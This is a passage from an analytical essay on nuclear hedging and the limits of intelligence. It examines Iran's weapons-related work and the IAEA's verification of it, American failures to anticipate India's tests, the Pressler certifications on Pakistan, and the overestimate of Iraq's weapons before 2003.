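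Some foreign critics have merged the two issues. North Korea's state news agency treated the proposed exception as proof that Japan wants its own arsenal, according to Fakti.bg's *Pyongyang*. In Global Times' *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording*, the Chinese scholar Lü Chao argues more carefully that reinterpreting one principle could begin to hollow out the whole policy. He may be right that the principles protect one another politically. But an exception for American weapons would not give Japan a warhead or any practice in making one. It would tie Japan more closely to the United States, which gives an insurance hedger a reason not to build a bomb.

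Another proposal in the same review could do more to change what outsiders can see. Takaichi's coalition agreed in 2025 to pursue submarines that carry long-range missiles and use "next-generation" propulsion, and the smaller coalition party has explicitly asked for nuclear power. *Revising the Three Security Documents* (Kubota 2026) reports that the government's expert panel was divided over whether to commit to this now. The missiles would be conventional, but a standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from routine inspection to fuel naval reactors if it first makes arrangements with the IAEA. If Japan used that provision, it would hold nuclear material outside routine inspection for the first time. The submarines' supporters expect it to take more than ten years to prepare the reactors, ships and crews.

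## Can weapons work be told apart from civilian work? The evidence from Iran

Inspectors and intelligence agencies have spent more than twenty years trying to determine which parts of Iran's nuclear program were meant for weapons. Their success has depended mostly on the kind of work they were examining. Enriching uranium to a few percent is equally useful for power stations and bombs, so it is a poor guide to purpose. Enriching it to 60 percent has few civilian uses. Engineering a complete nuclear device, with explosives, detonators and a missile to carry it, points to a weapon, although most of the separate tasks have other uses.

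### Enrichment and the 2007 estimate

In November 2007 the American intelligence agencies finished a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, their most authoritative kind of assessment. The public summary, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), begins with the agencies' high-confidence judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. In 2005 they had been just as confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons.

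A footnote to that opening sentence defined the weapons program as warhead design, weaponization, and secret uranium conversion and enrichment. It left out the conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. Iran had resumed its declared enrichment in January 2006 and was installing centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site. By this definition, Iran could have halted its weapons program while still getting closer to having the material for a bomb.

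The rest of the summary was less reassuring than its first sentence. The agencies believed, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons, but they did not know whether it intended to at the time. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire program.

The release caused an uproar. President George W. Bush complained that the estimate "had a big impact—and not a good one", according to a CIA case study. Critics blamed the footnote. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that the agencies had hidden an extremely narrow definition there and had wrongly treated warhead work as the main threat.

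The critics were right about timing, since a government that wanted to know how soon Iran could have a bomb had to watch the centrifuges. But the agencies were also trying to establish what Iran was working towards, and they could not tell that from declared enrichment. The definition was reasonable for that purpose, though it should have been in the main text, because most people would assume that a "nuclear weapons program" includes making the material for a bomb.

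The footnote also made secrecy the test of whether enrichment counted as weapons work, but this test is less reliable than it looks. Iran built Natanz in secret until an exile group exposed the site in 2002, and then declared it, so by this test the plant became civilian without any change to its machines. The secrecy was not clearly a violation either. The rules that then applied to Iran normally required a state to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

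### Enrichment to 60 percent

Iran's civilian explanation is much weaker for its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Its main research reactor, in Tehran, runs on fuel enriched to 20 percent, and power reactors need far less. Iranian officials said in 2021 that they wanted the 60 percent uranium to make medical isotopes. Iran used a little of it for that in 2022, but this cannot account for a stock that had reached 440.9 kilograms by June 2025.

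Iran defended the practice in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a note its diplomats sent to the IAEA. They wrote that the level of enrichment matched Iran's technical needs for peaceful work "on a developmental scale", but did not say what those needs were. They also argued that no IAEA rule limits how highly a state may enrich uranium, as long as inspectors can monitor it. This is correct, and the IAEA has accepted that enrichment under safeguards is not prohibited in itself, but it was concerned that no other non-nuclear-weapon state was enriching to this level.

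Several countries have used highly enriched uranium in research reactors and to make isotopes, so The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* overstates the case in claiming that such uranium has no peaceful purpose. Iran, however, lacked a civilian use for so much of it.

The civilian explanation for Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium is weak, but Iran may have wanted the stockpile to bargain for sanctions relief or better terms in a new deal, rather than to build a bomb. It let inspectors measure the stockpile until June 2025, which is consistent with that purpose. Enrichment to 60 percent is therefore good evidence against a purely civilian program, but much weaker evidence that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

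### AMAD and the assessment of 2015

The clearest evidence of weapons work concerns an organised program that Iran ran until 2003. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) traces its origins to the late 1980s. According to the agency's information, Iran consolidated the work in the early 2000s as the AMAD Plan, under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran stopped the plan in late 2003, and staff cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces so that little would remain to show what they had been doing.

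The agency examined twelve areas, including purchasing, nuclear material, detonators, explosives, computer modelling, a neutron source to start the chain reaction, preparations for a test, and a new payload for Iran's Shahab-3 missile. Together, these activities point to a weapon much more clearly than any one does alone. A mining company may need detonators and an army may want better explosives, but neither would also need a neutron source and a plan for a nuclear test.

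Iran denied that AMAD had existed, although it confirmed much of what the IAEA knew about the organisations involved. In 2015, as part of the nuclear deal, Iran agreed to answer the agency's remaining questions. The agency accepted some of Iran's explanations and rejected others.

| Subject | Iran's explanation | The IAEA's judgement in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Gchine uranium mine | A declared mine | Activities were consistent with Iran's declarations |
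| Specialised detonators | Safer handling of conventional explosives, and later oil and gas wells | Relevant to a nuclear device, but with growing civilian and conventional military uses |
| Systems for setting off explosives at several points | Conventional munitions | Relevant to a nuclear device and to a small number of other uses |
| Computer models of a nuclear device | No such work took place | Iran did this work before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but it was incomplete and fragmented |
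| A building at the Parchin military site | A store for chemicals used in making explosives | Samples and satellite images did not support this |

The agency tested the detonator explanation mainly by checking dates. Iran said accidents had led it to seek safer detonators, and listed five. The agency found that these came from the wrong period and had nothing to do with the detonator program. Iran then listed six more from the right period, but at least one apparently did not involve a detonator. The agency accepted that using the detonators in oil and gas wells fitted industry practice, but Iran dated the industry's need for them to about 2007, and that need could not explain work done between 2000 and 2003.

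The agency suspected that Iran had installed a large chamber at Parchin for explosives experiments. It first asked to visit in February 2012. Over the next few years, satellite images showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. When the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, went inside in September 2015, there was no chamber. Samples contained no trace of the chemicals that Iran said it had stored there. The agency could therefore reject Iran's explanation, but it could no longer establish what had happened in the building.

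Iran declined to explain some subjects at all, saying it could not discuss certain explosives modelling because the work had important conventional military uses. This may have been true, since any state would hesitate to describe its munitions research to foreigners, but a state hiding warhead research could conveniently give the same reason.

The evidence that pointed most clearly to a weapon was also some of the hardest to check. Nearly everything the agency knew about the missile payload came from a set of documents that other governments had given it. Inspectors confirmed that two of the workshops named in the documents existed and had suitable equipment. This made the documents more credible but did not show what the workshops had produced.

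The IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear device before the end of 2003. Some activities continued afterwards, but not as part of a coordinated effort, and the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. It judged that none of the work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. On 15 December 2015 the agency's board closed its consideration of the matter.

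### Section T

The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to avoid future arguments about purpose by naming specific activities. Section T of its first annex listed four activities that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive device and divided them by whether they had plausible other uses.

The Iran nuclear deal banned neutron sources driven by explosives and computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. It also banned two kinds of equipment suitable for developing a nuclear device: systems that detonate explosives at several points, and certain high-speed cameras and X-ray machines for studying explosions. Iran could have this equipment for non-nuclear purposes, but only if the Joint Commission, made up of the parties to the deal, approved and the work was open to monitoring.

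Under these rules, Iran broke the deal if it had a multipoint explosive system suitable for a nuclear device and had not asked for approval. Nobody had to prove what the system was for. Unlike the limits on enrichment, Section T had no end date. This made sense because Iran had a plausible civilian need for enriched uranium but would never have a civilian need for a model of a nuclear bomb.

Section T did not explain how anyone would check that Iran was complying. In September 2017 Amano said that the IAEA's tools were limited because Section T, unlike other parts of the deal, did not commit Iran to submit declarations or provide access. Russia argued that the agency had no authority over the section. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, replied that without inspections the deal was "an empty promise". Iran refused to consider inspections of its military sites, the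 most likely places for the work that Section T covered.

Supporters of inspection could reasonably argue that the deal allowed it. Another section let the IAEA request access to undeclared sites if it was concerned about activities "inconsistent with" the agreement, and work banned by Section T would seem to qualify. Later in 2017 the agency began to list Section T among the commitments it was monitoring, but it gave no details of how it was doing so.

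Even with full access, inspectors would have had trouble enforcing some of these bans. A few specialists can model a bomb on ordinary office computers, so inspectors would have needed a tip about where to look. Section T was much clearer than the NPT about what was forbidden, but it relied largely on intelligence agencies to detect violations.

### The archive

Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse in January 2018 and removed a large part of Iran's records of its nuclear weapons work. On 30 April Netanyahu presented some of them on television and said that AMAD's goal had been to design, produce and test five nuclear warheads for missiles. Such a plan goes well beyond the "feasibility and scientific studies" that the IAEA had described, though it does not show that engineers had completed the work. The day after the presentation, the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 assessment.

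Iran called the documents forgeries, and Israel chose which of them to release, so they need support from other sources. The documents seem to have added the most information on subjects where inspectors had been blocked. *Taleghan 2*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reports that the archive revealed much about nuclear weapons work at two buildings at Parchin.

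Some documents in the archive also describe how Iranian officials separated weapons work from other research. According to a July 2018 New York Times report, they discussed in 2003 which parts of the program could continue openly and which they would have to hide. One scientist warned that they could not do neutron research openly because they had no innocent explanation for it. If the documents are genuine, the people running the program drew nearly the same line between weapons work and other research as the negotiators of Section T did twelve years later.

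The archive supports the American judgement that the organised program stopped in 2003, but it also suggests that officials meant to preserve some of the work. The records could save time if Iran restarted, so a state that wanted to keep its option open would have good reason to keep them. But they are weak evidence of a later decision to build a bomb, because governments also store the files of abandoned projects.

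### Four old sites and the report of May 2025

Inspectors did find physical evidence that part of the early program had used undeclared uranium. In 2019 and 2020 they took samples at three undeclared sites, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and found man-made uranium particles at all three, as Rafael Grossi told the IAEA board (2025). The agency also investigated a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran.

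Iran complained in its note that the agency's conclusions came entirely from baseless claims by its enemy, Israel. Foreign intelligence may well have directed inspectors to the sites, but the inspectors collected the particles themselves, which partly answers the objection.

Iran offered a different explanation for each place.

Iran attributed the uranium at Marivan to another country, which it said had once run a mine and a chemical laboratory there and had contaminated the area. The IAEA called this "possible" and had no further questions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. But the agency also judged that Iran had carried out explosive experiments at the site in preparation for using neutron detectors. It therefore accepted a possible source for the uranium without accepting everything Iran said about the site.

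The agency believed that Iran had run a small undeclared uranium plant at Varamin between 1999 and 2003. Iran said the site had extracted sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial chemical, until this became uneconomic in 2004. Inspectors found no trace of sodium sulphate. Iran replied that this did not prove the chemical had never been there.

Iran described Turquzabad as an area of warehouses for goods such as detergents, textiles and scrap metal. It said sabotage was the only explanation it could find for the uranium particles there, and it blamed sabotage at Varamin too. Saboteurs could have spread uranium particles, but Iran had not given the agency enough information to support the claim. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran never provided a technically credible explanation for either site.

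In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked for a comprehensive assessment of unresolved questions about Iran's nuclear program, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, delivered it on 31 May 2025 and concluded that the sites at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme carried out by Iran until the early 2000s" (quoted in The National, 2025). Iran then kept nuclear material or equipment from this program at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, according to a Washington research group's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025).

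Many of these findings were already known. Cyprus Mail's *Damning report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) notes that the IAEA had become more definite in pointing to coordinated, secret work, some of it relevant to making nuclear weapons. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* reports that the agency still could not determine what had happened to the undeclared material.

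Iran argued that the board had closed these questions in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* finds this unconvincing. The board had closed an inquiry into weapons research, but ten years later the agency was trying to account for nuclear material. Under its safeguards agreement, Iran had to declare that material no matter how long ago it had used it.

The IAEA also reported that it had no credible indications that Iran was currently running an undeclared structured program of the earlier kind, a finding Iran's diplomats were glad to quote. This was compatible both with the rest of the report, which was mostly about events more than twenty years old, and with Iran having preserved the knowledge to start again.

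On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over the undeclared material and sites.

### After the inspectors left

The IAEA had known much more about Iran's declared uranium than about its past weapons research. In a note citing the agency's figures, Iran counted 493 inspections in 2024. The agency concluded that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use that year, but it could not rule out undeclared material, partly because Iran had stopped applying its additional protocol in February 2021. Inspectors had also lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops at that time.

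The IAEA stopped its inspections when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and it withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. A new Iranian law suspended cooperation in July. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume it, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to a statement to the agency's board (IAEA, 2025). Iran ended the Cairo agreement that month, and the agency stopped its inspections again when a second war began in February 2026. By June it had regained access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

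The agency still has a good estimate of what Iran owned on the day of the first attack, because it had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. It cannot confirm where this material is now. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that it remained near Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in tunnels. In February, satellite images had shown the agency regular vehicle traffic around a tunnel entrance. The vehicles could have been moving uranium out, repairing damage or protecting the site from another attack.

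Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

In its report of 13 November 2026, quoted in the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA stated that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material from peaceful activities. The statement is not an accusation, because without access the agency could neither establish diversion nor rule it out. It would need evidence that some uranium had gone missing or had gone to an unauthorised use to find that Iran had diverted it, and to conclude that Iran had diverted none, it would need to locate the material, measure it and compare the result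 with its records.

The agency would have had to write the same sentence whether the uranium was lying untouched under rubble at Isfahan or Iran had taken it to a hidden centrifuge plant, so the statement does not make either possibility more likely. But the agency has withdrawn an assurance it could give for 2024.

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of weapons work. A state that had moved its uranium to a secret plant would keep inspectors out, but so might a state that feared their findings would help an attacker choose the next targets. Iran told the IAEA that it could not resume normal inspections while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists that Iran cannot suspend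 its safeguards obligations under any circumstances.

Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement lets the board act without a finding of diversion if the agency "is not able to verify" that none has occurred. Without this provision, a state could escape consequences by keeping inspectors away from the evidence. The board used the provision in June 2025, before the attacks, because of the undeclared material. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

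Iran made the opposite mistake in its 2025 note by claiming that the lack of any evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of the program. Inspectors were visiting the plants almost daily at that time, so the lack of evidence was some evidence that the declared uranium had not been diverted. But it could not rule out weapons research that used no nuclear material.

If Iran let inspectors back in, they could weigh the uranium and perhaps account for nearly all of it. Reconstructing how many centrifuges Iran had made since 2021 would be much harder. Even a perfect account of the uranium would not rule out the computer modelling and explosives research that Section T had tried to forbid.

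## Why were outsiders surprised when hedging states crossed the threshold?

India surprised the United States with nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998. American agencies had followed its program since the 1950s and knew fairly well what it could build, so neither surprise came from ignorance of India's capability.

A hedging state can surprise outsiders for three reasons. Outsiders may lack facts, because the state hid them or because nobody looked. They may have the facts but misread them. Or the state may decide so late that there is little to see before it acts. More satellites and agents can supply missing facts, and might have done so sooner at Dimona, but they cannot correct a wrong assumption or detect a decision that a government has not yet made.

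### India in 1974

India's plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada that used American heavy water, both under weak safeguards. In 1964 India opened a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, to separate the plutonium. It had promised both suppliers to use the reactor peacefully, but it refused to sign the NPT.

American analysts saw signs of India's nuclear hedging in the 1960s. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson 2006) includes forty declassified documents. In 1965 the intelligence agencies noted that India might describe an underground test as peaceful. In 1966 the CIA wrote that Indian scientists were reportedly doing a limited amount of research to shorten the time India would need to build a weapon once it decided to.

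In late 1971 and early 1972, several secret sources told American intelligence that India was about to test. The State Department's intelligence bureau found the reports credible enough to review the question. In January 1972 its analysts wrote that India could test in an abandoned mine or a similar site that would be hard to find. They added that Washington had given the subject a "relatively modest priority", so a determined effort to hide the preparations might well succeed. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) published this warning along with much of what officials wrote over the next two years.

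| Date | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| March 1972 | Head of Canada's atomic energy agency | "No chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi was prime minister and Homi Sethna ran India's atomic energy commission |
| June 1972 | Ryohei Murata, a Japanese diplomat | India had decided to test, and would do so in the Thar Desert |
| August 1972 | American intelligence agencies, in a special estimate | Chances "roughly even" |
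| April 1973 | American consulate in Bombay | India "may well have decided" to test |
| January 1974 | American embassy in New Delhi | An early test was less likely than in previous years |

Murata was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, but Washington discounted his view because it was not his ministry's official position.

India tested a nuclear device under the Thar Desert on 18 May 1974 and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), the US intelligence agencies' own post-mortem by the Intelligence Community Staff, criticised the August 1972 estimate for "waffling judgments". Its investigators thought the evidence in the estimate justified odds of 60 to 40 in favour of a test. The criticism is fair but minor, because few officials would have acted differently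 on 60 percent than on 50.

The timing mattered more. George Perkovich, a historian of the Indian program, conjectures that Indian scientists began concentrated work on the components in spring 1972 and that Gandhi approved the final preparations in September. If so, the agencies' August estimate, in which they judged the question open, was reasonable when they wrote it. But from October 1972 until the test twenty months later, while India was making those preparations, the agencies paid less attention to the program and produced less and less about it.

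The agencies also neglected the leads they had. In early 1973 Raja Ramanna, the director of the Trombay research centre, was refusing access to John Pinajian, the US Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India, for an experiment that India had already approved. Ramanna was then directing work on the device. The consul in Bombay passed on Pinajian's suspicions but cautioned that they were "subjective and impressionistic". A month later Pinajian got into the centre and found that its experimental staff were absent. According to the post-mortem, the agencies should have followed this up.

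The agencies may have had pictures of the test site. Analysts had requested satellite photography, but nobody asked the government's photographic interpreters to study it. Censors removed most of the passage on satellites, so the Archive can only infer that the photographs covered the Thar Desert. The investigators also found that each office tended to assume another was responsible for finding hard evidence of India's intentions.

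Observers saw "no sense of urgency" and suspected that this reflected policymakers' attitudes. Nixon and Kissinger were occupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union and placed little value on the NPT. When officials sent Kissinger a study in September 1972 on how to head off an Indian nuclear test, it sat on his desk. The United States therefore mainly lacked information in 1974, mostly because it had not tried very hard to get it.

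Britain had thought more carefully about what sort of test it could expect to detect. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German intelligence estimates, describes a 1969 British assessment that ministers would have six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground one. The assessment made an exception for an explosion meant only to demonstrate India's ability, which India could arrange at short notice and probably conceal for some time. The 1974 test arguably fell within this exception.

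After failing to foresee India's nuclear test, American analysts overestimated how willing India was to arm itself. In August 1974, about three months after the test, they thought it likely that India would start a secret program to make a few weapons. But India did little in the 1970s to turn its device into a usable warhead, and *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* dates its decision to build an arsenal to 1989.

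### India in 1998

American satellites detected preparations for another Indian test in 1995, and pressure from Washington persuaded the government to call it off. India learned from this what the satellites could see, partly because American diplomats had confronted Indian officials with the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* cites James Risen and Tim Weiner of *The New York Times*, who reported after the 1998 tests that the United States might have helped India hide them. American analysts had also seen India come close to testing several times and pull back, and Richelson suggests that the 1995 episode helped convince them that it would pull back again.

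In March 1998 the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) came to power after promising in its campaign to "induct" nuclear weapons into India's arsenal. On 13 April the CIA finished a paper on the new government's problems and prospects. The paper hardly mentioned nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent. India carried out the first of that year's nuclear tests on 11 May.

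Responding to the White House's first comments on India's nuclear tests, Pike (1998) points out in *A Major Intelligence Failure* that the national security adviser still could not independently confirm the tests that afternoon. When the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, what had happened, Tenet replied, "Senator, we didn't have a clue", according to an account of his memoirs in DNA (*CIA failed to detect Indian nuke tests in 1998*).

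Tenet gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to investigate. The full report is still classified, but Jeremiah described his findings to reporters on 2 June, and the CIA released a list of recommendations.

Jeremiah's best-known finding concerned the mindset of analysts, who had not believed that the BJP would carry out its promise. He thought intelligence and policy officials had assumed that Indian leaders would weigh the consequences of a test much as Americans would. Those consequences were serious, since American law required sanctions. The party's leaders evidently valued the bomb more, or feared sanctions less, than American officials expected.

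It was reasonable to doubt the BJP's campaign promise. The party and its predecessor had called for an Indian bomb since the 1960s, so treating each statement as a warning would have produced many false alarms. But the promise meant much more once the party could carry it out. By April 1998 the analysts should have asked what would stop the BJP from testing, and the CIA's paper barely addressed that question.

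Jeremiah also found problems with intelligence collection. India had built much of its program itself, which left fewer foreign suppliers and purchases for the agencies to watch. He recommended changes to how the agencies assigned satellites and other sources to targets, trained staff, and worked together. Much of this resembled the advice given in 1974, which had little effect. A review in October 1976 found that the officials who set intelligence priorities were still unsure how much policymakers cared about proliferation.

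India had also concealed its preparations well. The day after the first tests, the CIA (1998) acknowledged that the Indians had gone "to some lengths" to hide their activities and intentions. In an interview quoted in DNA's *CIA failed to warn of Indian N-tests and how*, Richelson attributed the surprise to both American failure and Indian security.

India's late decision to test in 1998 made concealment easier. By Indian accounts, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee approved the tests in early April, about five weeks before they took place. The scientists already had devices and the shafts to test them in, so they needed little new construction. India's 1974 test, by contrast, came about twenty months after its probable approval. With better analysis, Washington could have known in 1998 that a test was likely, but it had very little time to find physical proof.

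A warning might not have prevented the tests. American pressure had worked in 1995, but on a government less committed to testing. The BJP had campaigned on the issue and would have lost political support at home by backing down. A warning might still have delayed the tests, and the White House would at least have known about them in advance.

The tests also revealed an arsenal that already existed. India had probably been able to deliver nuclear weapons since about 1990, a more important step that its government had taken without a test or an announcement.

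### Pakistan and the word "possess"

American intelligence about Pakistan in the 1980s was good. A declassified memorandum described by the Los Angeles Times (1992) shows that the State Department knew by June 1983 that Pakistan had an active nuclear weapons project. The United States still gave Pakistan military aid until 1990 because it needed Pakistan's help to supply the rebels fighting Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

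In 1985 Congress made this aid conditional through the Pressler amendment. Every year, the president had to certify in writing that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" (U.S. Code, *Assistance to Pakistan*) and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan acquiring one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* calls the first certification factual and the second a judgement, and argues that the amendment favoured continued aid.

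Pakistan could pass the factual test while enriching uranium, designing a warhead and making most of its parts, as long as it did not possess a finished device. In October 1986 President Reagan gave the certification even though intelligence reports described "dramatic progress" towards a weapon, according to *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a newspaper article in the CIA's files. An American official said the certification did not imply approval of the Pakistani program.

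The administration had set its own, stricter limit in 1984, when Reagan asked Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) documents the argument inside the government over whether to enforce such "red lines". By July 1987 Pakistan had already exceeded the 5 percent limit. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the US arms control agency, wanted to cut off aid under a separate law on nuclear smuggling, because he thought the president would otherwise lose credibility. In November, Adelman told the president in *Certification on Pakistan* (1987) that Secretary of State George Shultz recommended certifying again. On 17 December Reagan told Congress he had concluded that Pakistan did not possess a device.

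Enforcing the 5 percent line would have meant acting while Pakistan still had about a third of the enrichment work, and perhaps much of the weaponization, left to do. The legal line allowed Washington to wait until Pakistan had done nearly everything. It was also unclear whether finished but unassembled parts counted as a device, much as Rabin and Warnke had disagreed in 1968 over what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons.

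The *Los Angeles Times* called the continuing aid an apparent violation of the law. The 1983 memorandum alone doesn't prove a violation, since Reagan could have known about a weapons project and still truthfully certified that it had not yet produced a device. The second certification was harder to defend because Pakistan's program had advanced steadily while the aid continued.

In 1990 President George H. W. Bush could no longer give the certification, and Pakistan did not receive 28 F-16s it had ordered, as Pressler (1995) reminded the Senate. Pakistan had reportedly moved closer to a usable weapon by then. But Soviet troops had also left Afghanistan in 1989, so Washington had much less to lose by admitting what it knew. Anyone who relied on the yearly certifications might have concluded that Pakistan had suddenly crossed a threshold, although American officials had watched it approach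 for most of a decade.

### Iraq's doubt

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American intelligence made the opposite mistake, overestimating Iraq's weapons programs. In October 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program.

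Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion of Iraq, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear program after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had also destroyed its chemical stockpile that year, and its ability to restart the nuclear work had decayed since. Duelfer thought Saddam wanted to recover such weapons once the United Nations lifted its sanctions, but found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear program.

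According to Duelfer, Saddam left some doubt about his weapons mainly to deter Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. To end the sanctions, he had to convince the United Nations that he had none, but he did not want Iran to be sure of it. He could hardly reassure the inspectors privately, because they would report what they found. Many of his own generals believed that Iraq still had hidden weapons until he told them otherwise in late 2002.

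Duelfer relied partly on interviews with Saddam and his aides in captivity, and they had reasons to present their choices as strategy. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi records to argue that the ambiguity was less deliberate. Iraq had lied to inspectors in the early 1990s, so every later admission exposed earlier cheating, and officials did not always carry out orders to cooperate. She may well be right that much of the doubt came from these problems rather than from a plan to deter Iran. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a ruler can find others' uncertainty useful without having arranged it.

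Analysts misread Iraq's evasion as a sign that it had weapons. They had some reason to, since Iraq had evaded inspectors before when it did have something to hide, and the CIA had learned after the 1991 war that it had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program. Most agencies also misread physical evidence. They thought the high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for conventional rockets, and they were right.

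A lack of information also contributed, because inspectors were absent from Iraq between December 1998 and November 2002. When they returned, they found no sign of a revived nuclear program, but this did little to change minds in Washington. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* quotes the criticism that American intelligence was "unable and/or unwilling" to grasp that inspections had succeeded.

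The National Security Archive contrasts Iraq with India, where the White House's lack of interest had given analysts little reason to look. In 2002 the White House was intensely interested in Iraq, and the Archive suggests that this encouraged analysts to select evidence that Iraq had weapons. A presidential commission found in 2005 that nobody had pressed the analysts to change their judgements, but the analysts knew which conclusion their readers expected.

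### Do analysts usually overestimate or underestimate?

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount tried to establish which kind of error is more common. Their article *Misestimation* (2014) grew out of a conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), which examined 16 of about 25 states that had apparently tried to develop nuclear weapons. The study compared American estimates of each program with its progress, then tested explanations based on policy, culture, organisations and institutions.

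Overestimates were by far the most common result. Koch's article about Montgomery's research, in *Weapons grade*, gives an early count of nine overestimates among the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. The other seven were underestimates or correct estimates. The conference paper attributes the overestimates mainly to policy-related causes, with smaller contributions from the other three types of cause.

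Alex Bollfrass studied archives in several countries and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He reports in Good Authority, a political science site, that British and American estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) also finds a fairly good record. Miller examined nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966, and close to 80 percent of those he could test were correct. Most of the errors came early, and he thinks the agencies learned from them.

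These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. Montgomery and Mount reached one verdict on each country, so a country can count as a failure despite years of accurate reporting on its program. They also chose countries that had apparently sought weapons, which leaves out the many where analysts correctly predicted that nothing would happen. Bollfrass and Miller counted individual assessments, so routine correct ones raise the accuracy score. The choice of years matters too. Montgomery counts North Korea as an overestimate, while Bollfrass lists it among the countries whose ability American intelligence underestimated.

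Neither method measures how useful an estimate was. West German intelligence reported on India with little analysis, so it had few chances to be wrong. An estimate of "roughly even" is also hard to fault, whatever happens. An analyst who wrote every year from 1966 to 1971 that India was keeping its option open and had not decided to test would probably have been right every time. By the autumn of 1972 the same sentence was probably false, and the analyst's past accuracy would have given no sign of the change.

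## What can be inferred about a state that has not decided?

If an intelligence agency finds no evidence that a state has decided to build a bomb, the state may have hidden its decision or may not have made one.

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who chaired the US National Intelligence Council in 1993 and 1994, distinguished secrets from mysteries in *Peering into the Future*, a 1994 *Foreign Affairs* article. A secret is a fact that a spy could steal or a sensor could pick up, such as how many missiles of a certain type the Soviet Union had. A mystery is a question that nobody can answer yet. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin would be able to control Russian inflation a year later. Spying on Yeltsin would not have helped, because he didn't know either. Gregory Treverton, who later chaired the same council, makes nearly the same distinction but calls secrets "puzzles".

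Even the leader of an undecided state does not yet know whether it will build a bomb, so spies cannot discover the answer as they could discover a finished weapon, a hidden plant or a signed order. A source in the leader's office could truthfully report that he had made no decision, and the report could be out of date the next morning. The leader can prove what is in a plant by opening it to inspectors, but he has no comparable way to prove that he is undecided.

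### A worked example

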